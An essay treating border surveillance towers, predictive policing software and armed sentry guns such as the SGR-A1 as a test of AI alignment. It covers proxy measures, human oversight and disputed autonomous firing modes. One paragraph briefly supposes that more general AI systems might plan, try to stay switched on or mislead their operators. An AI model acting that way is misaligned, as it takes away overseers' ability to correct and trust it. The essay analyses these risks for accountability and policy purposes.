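# Autonomous Systems in Policing and Border Control as a Test of AI Alignment

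## What these systems do and why they bear on alignment

Police forces and border agencies now use software for some of the work that guards, analysts and patrol officers used to do. It monitors land, forecasts where crime will happen, rates how dangerous a person may be and, on at least one border, aims a gun. These systems are autonomous in the limited sense that they take in data, produce a result (for example, that a shape is a person or that a block will have a burglary tonight) and trigger an alert or an action before any human has analyzed the same data.

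AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or the people affected by it want, and of keeping it correctable when it does not. Whose wishes the system follows matters more in policing and border control than in most uses of AI, because those wishes can conflict. For example, a border agency wants its cameras to detect people who are trying to cross unnoticed.

### A tower, a forecast and a gun

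On a hilltop a few miles from Redford, Texas, stands an autonomous surveillance tower, a shiny pole about 30 feet high that The Marshall Project (2026) describes as easy to miss. The software in these border towers detects, classifies and tracks people and vehicles and alerts agents without constant human control. When someone walks across the land below, video, thermal and infrared sensors pick up a moving shape. If the software classifies the shape as a person, it alerts the US Border Patrol, and an agent decides whether to drive out. *Trump's $46 billion 'smart wall' with Mexico bets on AI and scale* (Santana, 2026) reports that proponents like this arrangement because agents can stay in the field instead of watching screens. Border Patrol is also looking into automating the next step with drones that would take off within five minutes of a tower's alert, though the procurement records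 show no decision to buy them (Rahman, 2026, *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border*).

Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. The police department of Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, subscribed to forecasts of places from the company Geolitica, formerly PredPol. Geolitica's software used crime incident reports to produce a daily list of locations, each with a type of crime and a patrol shift. In principle, a patrol car then goes to the block and its presence deters offenders. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, a 2023 investigation by The Markup, compared the forecasts with what happened. Other forecasts concern people. Joseph Cox of 404 Media, quoted on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page in September 2026, found that some Border Patrol units analyse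 Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers they don't suspect of any specific crime.

The South Korean company Samsung Techwin built the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that stands in the demilitarized zone (DMZ), the guarded strip between North and South Korea. A sentry gun is a fixed weapon that uses sensors to find and track targets and fires on command or, in some designs, by itself. According to *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), the SGR-A1 can detect an intruder up to two miles away in daylight, issue a spoken warning, recognise raised hands as surrender, and fire a machine gun if the intruder does not surrender.

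### The basic terms, in one shop

Suppose a shop buys camera software that flags likely shoplifters to a guard at the door. The owner wants to lose less stock without insulting honest customers.

The *specification* is the written or coded statement of what the system should achieve, including thresholds, training labels and contract requirements. In the shop, it consists of a contract clause about detecting theft, the video clips that staff labelled "theft" for training, and the score above which the guard's phone buzzes. The *objective* is what people build, tune or reward the system to achieve, whether or not anyone wrote it down. If the supplier earns a bonus for every customer the guard stops, and lowers the threshold each month to earn more, then the objective is to increase the number of stops, even though the contract specifies detecting theft.

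The number of stops is also a *proxy measure*, something countable used in place of the real goal. It is a poor one, since stops can rise while stock keeps disappearing. *Oversight* is people's ability to notice that a system is wrong and to correct or stop it in time. The owner has oversight if she counts her stock, hears the complaints and can change the threshold the same afternoon, but she has much less if only the supplier can change the settings.

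How far the guard should trust the phone depends on two quantities. The *base rate* is how common the thing sought is among everything the system examines, and *precision* is the share of alarms that are right. In an invented example, 10 of a day's 1,000 visitors steal, so the base rate is 1%. The software flags 8 of the thieves and 40 of the 990 honest customers. It has caught 80% of the thieves and wrongly flagged only about 4% of everyone else, but its precision is 8 out of 48, so five of every six people the guard stops have stolen nothing.

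If the guard's stops become next month's training clips, the software learns most about the people and aisles the guard already watched. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a system's output shapes the data it learns from next. If the guard comes to stop everyone the phone flags, and to relax whenever it is quiet, the guard shows *automation bias*, the tendency of operators to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without checking.

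### In the loop and on the loop

A machine with a *human in the loop* acts only after a person approves. If the shop's door could lock, for example, it would lock only when the guard pressed a button. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts unless a person intervenes, so the door would lock by itself and the guard could cancel.

Velez-Green applies the same distinction to the SGR-A1 and finds conflicting accounts. Samsung Techwin said that a person must act before the gun fires, while several outside reports describe a gun that can select and engage targets alone. The difference is largely in when a person acts. Velez-Green favours on-the-loop sentries for the DMZ, but concedes that an operator probably could not prevent the first wrongful shooting, only later ones. Staff can apologise to a shopper a minute after a door is wrongly locked, but if a gun fires unless a person intervenes,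 the intervention must come before the shot to protect the first person in range.

Both terms describe what happens after the software detects something, and neither covers what it misses. If a tower's software classifies a walker as an animal, it sends no alert, and the agent has nothing to approve or cancel. A system with a human in the loop for every alert may therefore have nobody checking for the people it overlooks. On a desert border, those can be the people in most danger.

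### Four places where a system can fail

A system of this kind can fail because its owners chose a bad goal, their measure represents the goal poorly, the machine performs badly on that measure, or people respond badly to its output. These failures need different fixes. Better image recognition, for example, will not help if no one is free to answer a surveillance tower's alerts.

The *goal* can be wrong even when every later step works. Velez-Green reports that the SGR-A1's software, as Samsung wrote it, treats every person it finds in the DMZ as hostile. The defence of that rule is that no civilians live there and most North Korean refugees have to leave through China. But a refugee could still walk south, and a gun that followed the rule perfectly would treat that person as an attacker. Velez-Green accepts that the rule depends on the place, and expects that an on-the-loop weapon would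 do more harm than good on the US–Mexico border.

Crime forecasting has a less obvious version of the problem, because a system whose goal is to send officers to the right block cannot produce other remedies, however accurate it becomes. The law professor Andrew Ferguson told The Markup that data on where crime happens deserve study, but that policing need not be the answer. In Newark, New Jersey, a different kind of analysis showed that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots, and a housing organisation used it to choose lots for affordable homes.

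The *measure* fails when the count does not reflect progress toward the goal. Geolitica's software learned from crime reports, and The Markup had to test it against crime reports too. But victims reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes in 2022, and some groups report crimes more readily than others. At the border, the usual count is of apprehensions. Rahman gives the official figure for the southwest border as 98,708 in fiscal 2026. That number falls if fewer people cross, but also if more people cross unnoticed, so it cannot show on its own which has happened. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has made eight recommendations since 2019 for better reporting of border security metrics. According to HSToday, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had carried out two of them by May 2026.

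When people ask whether a system works, they usually mean its *performance*. The Markup examined 23,631 Plainfield predictions from 2018 and counted a hit whenever a reported crime matched the predicted type, place and shift, which lasted more than eleven hours. Fewer than 100 predictions were hits, under half a percent. For burglary the rate was 0.1%. Unreported crimes would have counted as misses, so the true rate was probably higher, but even twice as many hits would leave it below 1%. The base rate explains part of this. The software issued about 80 predictions a day, while the city's highest daily total of reported crimes, across all types, was 22. Even if each of those 22 crimes had matched a different prediction, nearly three-quarters of an average day's predictions would have been wrong.

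The *human response* in Plainfield also failed, independently of the predictions. Officers recorded visits to 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, and officials said even those were coincidental because the department never used the software to direct patrols. Perfect predictions would therefore not have changed policing, while officers who followed the actual predictions would have spent their shifts at places where almost no matching crime came to light. In other cases, there are too few people to respond. GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Border Patrol's parent agency, has struggled to fill specialist jobs monitoring camera feeds along the Canadian border.

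Often nobody can say which of the four failed. On April 8, 2024, José Morales Bernal walked into southern New Mexico within range of three towers. His crossing should have set off a chain of alerts and human responses, according to O'Donnell and Guo (2026) in *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance*. Landfill workers spotted him before Border Patrol did. He died of exposure, and his body lay 360 feet from the nearest tower. A news summary of the same investigation, *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026), lists possible explanations from current and former agents and officials: algorithms that misclassified groups of people as cattle, towers that failed to capture crossings, and agents with no time to respond to alerts.

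Anduril, the company that built the three towers, replied that CBP operates them after delivery and that an incident nearby does not mean a tower missed a detection. The second point is sound, because agencies put towers where people cross, so some of the 1,050 deaths since 2015 would probably lie within range even if every alert had gone out. The total shows how much is at stake, but it is not an error rate. The same summary also reports that CBP does not formally investigate whether its surveillance should have detected the people who died. Without such investigations, neither the company nor its critics can show where the fault lay.

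### The case for using them as a test, and the doubt

These systems are attractive as a test of alignment because they have features that are hard to reproduce in laboratory tests. People can die when a system misses a walker or a gun misidentifies someone as an enemy. The systems also have a long record. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights nonprofit, traces US sensor towers to a 1997 programme, which the department's inspector general later faulted for few apprehensions and "needless investigations of legitimate activity". People also resist the systems, and research on the location of human remains, described in The Conversation, indicates that towers have pushed migrants onto more remote and more lethal routes. Finally, outside scrutiny is weak. According to sources in *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026),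 no one has ever audited the deaths near towers. GAO found that the department's law enforcement agencies are not required to seek advice on bias in their detection technology. *What AI surveillance sees in the Borderlands* (Rosenthal, 2026) profiles the artist Dylan Anthony Gonzales, who resorted to a freedom-of-information request to ask what one tower had recorded of him. Weak scrutiny makes the test realistic, but it also leaves a patchy record from which to judge the result.

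The main reason to doubt that these systems bear on alignment is that most of them are narrow tools with no aims of their own. A surveillance tower's classifier sorts shapes into classes. It does not make plans or try to stay switched on, and it cannot set out to mislead its operators. Much of alignment research concerns more general systems that might do those things, and a tower that labels people as cattle is not evidence about those systems. The failures may still be relevant to the work that people do around any AI system, such as choosing a goal, deciding how to measure it and assigning staff to respond to the system's output.

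The use of these systems is growing. GAO's 2026 assessment counted 803 towers in the field, with about 2,300 planned by March 2034. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) found 238 uses of AI in the department's 2025 inventory, of which 86 serve law enforcement. DHS classes 35 of those 86 as "high impact", the official term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The department reported these inventory figures itself, and its inspector general had earlier found 66 uses missing from the mandatory reports, so the true totals may be higher. DHS updated the inventory in July 2026, months after an April deadline, and one outside expert told FedScoop that the revisions were "puzzling and uneven".

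Users of crime forecasting are harder to count. An earlier investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo covered 38 US cities that used Geolitica's predictions, but the company was due to close at the end of 2023 and move its customers to another firm's patrol software.

### The order of an assessment

An auditor or legislator facing one of these systems will usually hear an accuracy figure first. It means little until one knows what the machine decides and what its owners count as an error, so those questions come earlier:

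1. What does the machine decide by itself, and what does a person still decide?
2. What do its owners build, tune and reward it to achieve, and does the written specification match?
3. Which measure stands for the goal, and does the system's own output influence that measure?
4. How often is the system wrong, in false alarms and in misses, at the base rate where it operates?
5. How do people change their behaviour to avoid it, and what does the change cost them or others?
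6. Can operators notice an error, and do they have the time, staff and authority to correct it?
7. Who outside the agency can inspect the system, and who can order it to stop?

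## Finding out what an armed sentry decides by itself

An armed sentry called "autonomous" may find intruders, aim or fire by itself. These powers are very different, so an assessment needs to establish first what the machine decides and what a person still decides at each step from sensing to firing.

### From sensing to firing

The steps are roughly the same on every sentry gun, though some guns skip one:

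1. *Detect.* A sensor registers that something has moved, or is warmer than its surroundings.
2. *Classify.* Software or a person sorts the thing into a category: animal or human, and perhaps friend or enemy.
3. *Challenge.* A recorded or live voice warns the person, who gets a chance to stop, give a password or surrender.
4. *Decide.* A person or a programmed rule settles whether the response justifies force, and how much.
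5. *Fire.* A signal releases the shot.

Having a person at the last step does not guarantee that the person makes the decision. Suppose an operator has to press a button before the gun fires, but sees only a box around a shape with the label "enemy", and has orders to shoot at anything with that label. The software has then effectively made the decision at step 2. An operator who watches live video, talks to the intruder and is allowed to refuse to shoot decides far more, even if the software does all the aiming.

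At each step, an assessor should ask who acts, what they can see, what rule they follow and what happens if they do nothing. The last question is the quickest check at step 5. If the gun still fires after the operator walks away, the operator was only on the loop.

### The SGR-A1, step by step

Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1 with Korea University, according to SlashGear's *Everything We Know About Samsung's Machine Gun Robots*. The gun detects intruders with three low-light cameras and heat and motion detectors. Velez-Green reports a range of two miles by day and one mile at night. SlashGear gives 2.5 miles by day and about half that at night, while Tom's Hardware's *Samsung to provide killer-robots to watch Korean DMZ* gives 500 metres. The reports may describe different versions of the gun.

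The detection range matters because it determines how long a human operator has to think. Velez-Green puts the machine gun's range at 800 metres. Someone walking at 5 km/h would take nearly half an hour to come within that range from two miles away, and about ten minutes from one mile away. If the 500-metre figure is right, the walker is already within the gun's range when the camera first detects movement. Hills and trees would shorten these times. An argument that the gun must fire by itself because people are too slow depends heavily on which detection figure is correct.

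Software does the first classification. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) describes pattern recognition that distinguishes humans from animals and other objects, but nobody seems to have published an error rate for it.

Accounts of the challenge also conflict. According to the reference service Military Periscope, the gun tries to identify a person by voice recognition and an access code. SlashGear adds that the speaker and microphone let friendly soldiers deactivate the weapon as they approach. But Tom's Hardware reports that the robot has no speaker for warning intruders. Without one, the gun could not warn intruders or give them a chance to answer, so an assessor would want to check that the gun has a working speaker.

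The most informative account of the last two steps comes from the 2010 trial. *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2014), a repost of a July 2010 story by the news agency AFP, relays a description from the South Korean agency Yonhap. The robot senses a possible threat and alerts a command centre. If the operator there cannot identify the intruder through the robot's audio or video link, the operator can order it to fire its gun or a 40 mm automatic grenade launcher. A person makes the decision, but failure to identify someone is a ground for shooting, so a poor picture or a silent intruder makes shooting more likely. Having a human in the loop does not correct this rule, because the human's role is to apply it.

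The choice at step 4 can also include how much force to use. IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin's latest* lists an acoustic device that makes intruders nauseous and machine guns that fire real or rubber bullets. Who chooses among these weapons, and in what order they are used, matters nearly as much as who fires them.

South Korea had tried to automate the border before the 2010 trial. Dunnigan (2008), in *Humans 1, Technology 0*, reported that the country had halted plans to replace guards along parts of the DMZ with sensors and armed robots after a year-long test. The sensors, from a project with Samsung as a contractor, were not sensitive or reliable enough to detect refugees or North Korean troops trying to cross. In 2010 the army installed a single SGR-A1, costing 400 million won (about $330,000), at a guard post in the central section of the DMZ. Yonhap quoted an unidentified official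 as saying that the ministry would deploy such robots along the whole frontier if the test succeeded.

Public reports do not give the result of that test. In 2015 Velez-Green cited reports of several operational units, but according to SlashGear the number remains classified and it is unclear whether any are still in use.

### The dispute over automatic fire

The best-known claim that the SGR-A1 can fire without a person comes from *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2008), a study of robot ethics for the US Office of Naval Research. The study says that a soldier can fire the gun, or the robot can do so itself in a "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". It cites no source for this or for an earlier passage that also says the South Korean system can fire autonomously, though it gives many references elsewhere.

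Velez-Green treats the study as confirmation and adds a remark by Myung Ho Yoo, who led Samsung's team. In 2007 Yoo told the engineers' institute IEEE that the decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green infers from "should" that the robot can make the decision. This is weak evidence, because an engineer might equally say "should" to explain why the team had built the gun to need a person. Velez-Green also cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several large news organisations. Having several sources would be stronger evidence if each had seen the gun or its documents, but they may have repeated one another.

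The opposing claim, that the sentry cannot fire by itself, comes mainly from its manufacturer, Samsung. The company told Popular Science in 2007 that a person must engage a key before hitting the "fire" button. In 2010 its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". In sales literature quoted by IFSEC Global, Samsung calls the product a "remote controlled system". But the company had a commercial reason to say this. Velez-Green, drawing on a comment by the campaigner Peter Asaro about South Korea's bad press, argues that neither Samsung nor the government could have admitted to an automatic mode if there was one. If Samsung would have denied an automatic mode whether or not it existed, its denial is weak evidence.

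Sources with less at stake than the company tend to support its account of how the gun was used. In Yonhap's account of the trial, an operator gives the order to fire. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons and has no motive to understate this one's autonomy, says in a photo caption that the robot fires "if a human grants the command", and calls it a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon. Neither source rules out that the gun also had an autonomous firing mode that nobody switched on.

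Both claims could be true. The ethics study may describe a prototype, while Huh may be describing the unit at the guard post two years later. Or the software may contain an automatic mode that Samsung locked before delivery. In 2010 the army apparently ran the gun with a person giving the order, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it could have run without one.

Engineering records could settle this, but further press statements will not. The most useful record would be the design of the firing circuit. If the operator's key physically interrupts the circuit, no software error or update can fire the gun while the key is off. If the key only sends a message to the software, the requirement for a key is part of the program, and an update could remove it. The ministry's contract requirements would show whether it asked for automatic fire, and the acceptance test records would show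 whether anyone tried it. An inspector could also test the gun on a range by presenting a dummy target while no operator is at the controls. Firing logs would show whether an operator's command came before every shot in service. An assessor would also need to know who can change the mode and whether a change leaves a record.

### When everyone in the zone is an enemy

Velez-Green concedes that robotic sensors, at least in 2015, could not distinguish combatants from non-combatants. Lin and colleagues explain that the gun does not have to make this distinction in the DMZ, because the army presumes that everyone who enters is hostile. This presumption uses location as a proxy for hostility. The software cannot determine whether a person means harm, but it may be able to determine whether it has detected a person and whether that person is inside the line.

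A sentry that uses "human" as a proxy for "enemy" can detect people perfectly and still be wrong about most of them. In an invented example, 20 people enter a guarded strip in a year: 12 soldiers from the defending side, 5 infiltrators and 3 defectors. The software labels all 20 as human and never mistakes a deer for a person, so it detects people without error. But if the sentry treats every human as an enemy, it is right about only 5 of the 20, a precision of 25%. To judge the rule, an assessor needs to know how many people from each group enter the strip, which image-recognition tests can't measure.

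The assumption that anyone in the DMZ is an enemy fails most clearly for defectors, some of whom walk south. In July 2025, South Korea's military announced that it had taken a North Korean civilian into custody after he crossed the demarcation line in the middle of the DMZ. Soldiers had tracked him and guided him out, which makes sense only if a person in the zone might not be an enemy. Dunnigan's account of the 2007 test also counts refugees among the people the sensors were supposed to detect.

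Civilians also live in the zone, in the farming village of Daeseong-dong in its southern half. A gun at a distant guard post poses no danger to people there, but a rule written for "the DMZ" would have to exclude the village. *South Korea to shrink security buffer zone to North Korea* (Sinico, 2026) reports that Seoul will ease restrictions on roughly 270 square kilometres near the border, after farmers complained that the rules made their work harder. This does not put farmers in front of the guns, but it weakens the assumption that nobody would stray there by accident.

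The gun's designers anticipated people who surrender, and the photograph captioned by Human Rights Watch shows a test with a surrendering soldier. But someone who is wounded or carrying a child may not be able to raise both hands for the software to recognise. Lin and colleagues ask whether military robots in general will recognise a wounded soldier and refrain from shooting. The laws of war protect both the wounded and those who surrender, so an armed robot must be able to recognise both.

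South Korean soldiers also enter the zone. On September 21, 2026, a North Korean mine injured three of them during an operation near the demarcation line (Bahk, 2026, *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson*). An access code would protect a soldier who remembers it and can say it loudly enough for the microphone to pick up, but an injured soldier may not be able to do so.

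Each exception therefore brings back some of the classification that the rule was meant to avoid. The gun has to distinguish a surrender from an attack and a friendly patrol from a hostile one, in poor light and at a distance, and a human operator has to do the same through a camera. The rule doesn't make these distinctions, and it may lead both the gun and the operator to skip them.

### Three other guns

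The Super aEgis II, made by the South Korean company DoDAAM, is better evidence than the SGR-A1 that a manufacturer can build a gun that fires automatically and then restrict it. Simon Parkin reported for the BBC in 2015 that an operator had to enter a password to unlock the turret and then give a manual command before it would shoot. A DoDAAM engineer told Parkin that the original version had an automatic firing system, but that customers asked for safeguards because they feared the gun might make a mistake.

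That history is mildly reassuring, since armed forces with strong reasons to want a fast gun chose a slower one. But the safeguard came from the buyers' specification, not from a limit of the technology, so another buyer could ask for something else. An assessor who looks at one installation should not assume that the next has the same safeguard.

Israel's Sentry Tech, made by the state-owned company Rafael, is a row of machine-gun turrets along the Gaza fence. Soldiers in a control room watch the camera feeds, aim and fire by remote control. This design clearly keeps a human in the loop, but that may not have been meant to be permanent. Barbara Opall-Rome of Defense News reported in 2007 that Israeli officers planned to keep a person in the loop for the first phases but hoped the system would eventually operate without human intervention.

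Remote control leaves classification to the operators, which is hard in Gaza. Farmers, protesters and armed men have all approached the fence, so a person's location is much weaker evidence of intent than it is in the DMZ. An operator who is out of danger might be more patient than a frightened soldier at the fence, but can see only what the camera shows. Remote control also depends on the link between the gun and the control room, which Hamas attacked in October 2023.

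In 2022 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that the army had mounted a remotely controlled device from the company Smart Shooter above a checkpoint in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. It could fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets, and the army described it as a trial for dispersing crowds. Smart Shooter is known for rifle sights that control the timing of a shot. The shooter picks a target and pulls the trigger, but the software holds back the shot until it calculates that the bullet will hit. If the checkpoint device works similarly, an assessor would have to ask what happens when the operator changes their mind, or a bystander moves, between the trigger pull and the shot.

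Hebron is also the least like a battlefield of these places. Residents pass the checkpoint on the way to school or work, so the DMZ's rule could not apply to them in any form. The milder ammunition reduces the harm from one wrong shot, but it may also make operators more willing to shoot. The number of shots and injuries over time would therefore measure harm better than the type of bullet.

### Whether such guns deter war

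Velez-Green argues that letting the SGR-A1 fire on the loop would help deter North Korea's leaders from starting a war. States often start wars when their leaders expect to gain from violence and think they will probably win. A stronger defence lowers the odds of winning, and starting a war and losing it is usually worse than keeping the status quo. A robot sentry would raise the alarm sooner than human guards, who weaken the defence because they get tired and bored and may be frightened or vengeful in battle.

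The argument for letting the guns fire without waiting for permission is that one operator may be watching several of them, and simultaneous attacks at different points could overwhelm that person. The defences have to cover 250 kilometres, with Seoul only 35 miles to the south, and must hold until reinforcements arrive. Guns that fire without waiting would make a breakthrough less likely, and so make an attack less attractive. Velez-Green answers those who fear that robots make wars easier to start by arguing that a fixed gun with a short range cannot be used to conquer territory. This is a good answer for the SGR-A1, but not for the mobile weapons that critics mostly have in mind.

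The deterrence argument also has a problem, however, because a threat deters only if the other side believes in it. Velez-Green thinks that South Korea could not admit to an automatic mode, and Samsung publicly denied having one. North Korea's leaders might suspect that it exists, which would have some effect, but they would be judging an attack plan less promising because of a capability that its owners deny having. If Seoul announced the mode to deter an attack, it would face the bad publicity that supposedly kept it silent.

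The gain from automatic fire may also be small. Tom's Hardware judged that the SGR-A1 was unlikely to hold back an invading army and would serve as an early warning system, which works equally well when a person decides whether to fire. The case for speed is much stronger for the US Navy's Phalanx, which Lin and colleagues describe. As a ship's last line of defence, it automatically finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles, which leave the crew almost no time to react. A person on foot may be in view for many minutes in daylight and, unlike a missile, can surrender. A split second could matter against a sniper, which is Velez-Green's example, but that is a reason for automatic fire at someone who is already shooting, not at everyone who enters the zone.

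An armed sentry that decides by itself when to fire could also escalate a clash. On May 3, 2020, North Korean troops fired several rounds at a South Korean guard post. The South replied with 20 warning shots and a broadcast, and no one is known to have been hurt. PBS reported that a preliminary South Korean analysis found the shooting was probably not a calculated provocation. The *2020 Defence White Paper* from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense nevertheless calls it a provocation. If the same military could describe the same shots in both ways, a gun's sensors are unlikely to establish what the other side intended.

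The response that morning also shows what "remotely fired" meant in practice. According to Asia Business Daily, a battalion commander on his way to work ordered soldiers to fire at the northern post at 7:56. Between 8:01 and 8:04, soldiers tried to fire a K-6 machine gun from the control room, but its firing pin had broken, and they tried three times to fix the fault without success. Automatic fire would have avoided the delay before the first attempt, but the broken pin would still have stopped the gun from firing.

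Human soldiers make errors too, which helps Velez-Green's case. The Korea Times (2025) reported that in April 2025 a soldier at a guard post in the DMZ accidentally fired a heavy machine gun towards the North, and the military broadcast a message saying it was a mistake. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported another accidental shot the following month. The South notified the North at once and saw no unusual activity in response. Both incidents stayed small because someone knew immediately that the shot was an accident and said so. If an automatic gun shot a defector or a lost soldier, it would have followed its rule correctly. The South would then have to convince the North, which would have little reason to believe it, that it had not wanted the result of its own instructions.

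A malfunction can do far more harm than a stray round. Lin and colleagues cite a semi-autonomous South African army cannon that malfunctioned in October 2007, killing nine of the army's own soldiers and wounding 14. Velez-Green proposes shutting a malfunctioning gun down with a signal from a remote post or a switch on the gun itself. Both methods depend on an operator noticing the problem in time, and a rapid-fire weapon can do great damage before anyone reaches a switch. The remote signal also needs a working link.

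Velez-Green makes a plausible case that automated detection strengthens the border, but a much weaker case that automatic fire adds enough deterrence to justify its risks. To support the second claim, he would need evidence that attacks succeed because operators take too long to approve a shot, or that leaders think attacks would succeed for that reason. He offers none, and it is hard to see how anyone could collect it.

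### What South Korea plans now

South Korea's current plans stem more from its low birth rate than from deterrence theory. In April 2026, the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, set out a restructuring that would assign fewer troops to front-line guarding and rely more on AI-based surveillance and mobile response units (*Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage*, The Korea Times, 2026). The number of guards would fall from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040 (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The country's active-duty force had already shrunk from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025.

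Of the five steps, the plan automates detection and probably much of classification, and leaves the response to soldiers who arrive from elsewhere. None of these reports says that the new systems will fire by themselves. But with 16,000 fewer people on the line, each remaining soldier has more alarms to judge and further to travel. This could put pressure on a ministry to automate the later steps too, which an auditor should watch for.

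The military is short of computing power. Asia Business Daily's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them* reported in April that the military estimated it needed about 50,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI software, and had around 500. Security rules forbid it to use commercial cloud providers, and its own data centres lack the space, power and cooling for many more GPUs. The estimate covers military AI generally, so the guarding plan might need far fewer, but the shortage makes the 2040 target look less generous.

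The army also wants to send robots and drones into the DMZ instead of soldiers, which its chief of staff, General Kim Kyu-ha, proposed after the mine explosion in September 2026. They would scout and search, and Bahk does not describe them as armed. Kim warned that one could stray across the demarcation line and set off an unintended incident. Even an unarmed robot therefore carries some risk of escalation, because a navigation error could look like an incursion. Kim said that he and the US commander in Korea agreed on thorough testing first, and the army is considering using digital replicas of the terrain for some of the tests.

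The stated policy for armed systems is to keep people in command. *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* (Bahk, 2026) covers an October exercise in which drones sent live footage for AI-assisted targeting before mortar and drone strikes. Army leaders there described a shift towards unmanned equipment under human command and control, and acknowledged a shortage of operators. "Command and control" could mean that a person approves every strike or that one person supervises many machines at once, and the shortage makes the second more tempting.

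### The UN talks after November 2026

No international treaty specifically addresses who must decide whether to fire. Governments have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an agreement with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

Its review conference in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The members gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led the push for a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported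 or were open to negotiating one.

Reports differ on who was responsible for the block. Jurist and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) name both the United States and Russia. Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, attribute it to Russia. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons and raised procedural objections, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. The Swiss chair called the outcome a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

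Whether a future instrument covers a particular sentry gun will depend a good deal on its wording. UN guidance defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. The SGR-A1 falls outside that definition according to Samsung, but within it according to Lin and colleagues. A gun like the Super aEgis II, which requires a password for automatic fire, could be covered or not, depending on whether the drafters regulate what a weapon can do or how its owner has set it. If they regulate the setting, an inspector would need continuing access to the gun, because the owner could change the setting after an inspection.

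Even a strong treaty might not cover police use. The convention's amended first article excludes riots and other internal disturbances that fall short of armed conflict, so a police force that mounted the same gun over a street at home could remain outside its rules. The limits would then have to come from human rights law, national legislation and the contract under which the police bought the gun.

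## Writing down what a border tower is built to achieve

A surveillance tower on the US border carries no weapon. Its software either sends an alert or doesn't, and agents do the rest, so the machine's decisions are easier to identify than a sentry gun's. The tower's purpose is less clear. In his 2024 State of the Union address, President Joe Biden said that border measures would "save lives and bring order to the border", as The Intercept (2024) reported. A tower might do one without the other. To keep order, an agency needs to know where people are crossing and stop them, but to save lives it has to reach people in time, including those too weak to keep walking.

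DHS has not approved a full set of goals for its towers. An assessor therefore has to infer their objective from the law that funds them, the contracts, the tests the towers must pass and the statistics the government uses to judge the border.

### From radar to alert

San Marcos Corridor News' *CBP's Autonomous Surveillance Towers Declared A Program Of Record* reprints CBP's 2020 announcement, which describes how an autonomous tower works. Radar scans the land for movement, the tower turns a camera towards whatever moved, and algorithms analyse the picture to identify "items of interest", such as people or vehicles. The tower then alerts an agent. According to the federal programme description in HigherGov's *CBP*, the alert is visible and audible and reaches agents through a web page and a phone app. Construction Dive adds that agents can then decide what the item is and whether it poses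 a threat.

Each step works only on what the previous step passed on. The camera turns because the radar detected movement, and the agent sees a picture because the algorithm labelled it as interesting. This saves a lot of labour, since most of what moves in a desert doesn't concern Border Patrol. It also makes the tower better suited to finding people on the move than casualties. Someone who has collapsed from heat isn't moving, so the tower may never detect them if it hasn't already. The announcement does not cover whether the software keeps tracking a person who stops, or sends a different alert when somebody has lain in one place for an hour.

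Axios' *San Diego's "virtual border wall"* (2023) reports that vendors say they can also set towers to ignore certain areas, such as homes on private ranches. This protects residents' privacy, but the tower would also ignore a stranger in trouble near the house.

The network includes older towers that rely on people to monitor the feeds, and CBP is adding autonomous functions to many of them. Advertised ranges differ widely across tower types. Defense Daily reports that an autonomous tower can identify a person at up to 1.5 miles and a vehicle at more than 2.5, while the older Integrated Fixed Towers reach 6.2 miles. EFF cites a reported range of 7.5 miles for the Remote Video Surveillance System, the oldest of the main types still in use.

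### What Congress paid for

In July 2025 Congress gave CBP $6.168 billion to spend by the end of September 2029 on border technology, including towers, cargo scanners, aircraft and the screening of travellers. *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025), in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, bars CBP from using the money to buy or deploy towers along the southwest and northern borders unless it has "tested and accepted" them as autonomous. Congress defined an autonomous system as one designed to "accurately detect, identify, classify, and track items of interest in real time", so that it can adjust its own operation without continuous human control.

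This definition describes how a tower should work, but not what it should achieve. A tower could meet it on a stretch of border where no agent ever answered an alert. "Accurately" comes closest to a standard, but Congress put no number on it. A tower that finds 60% of walkers and one that finds 99% could both pass, depending on the test CBP sets. "Items of interest" is just as open, since it covers both a smuggler and a person dying of thirst, though they need very different responses.

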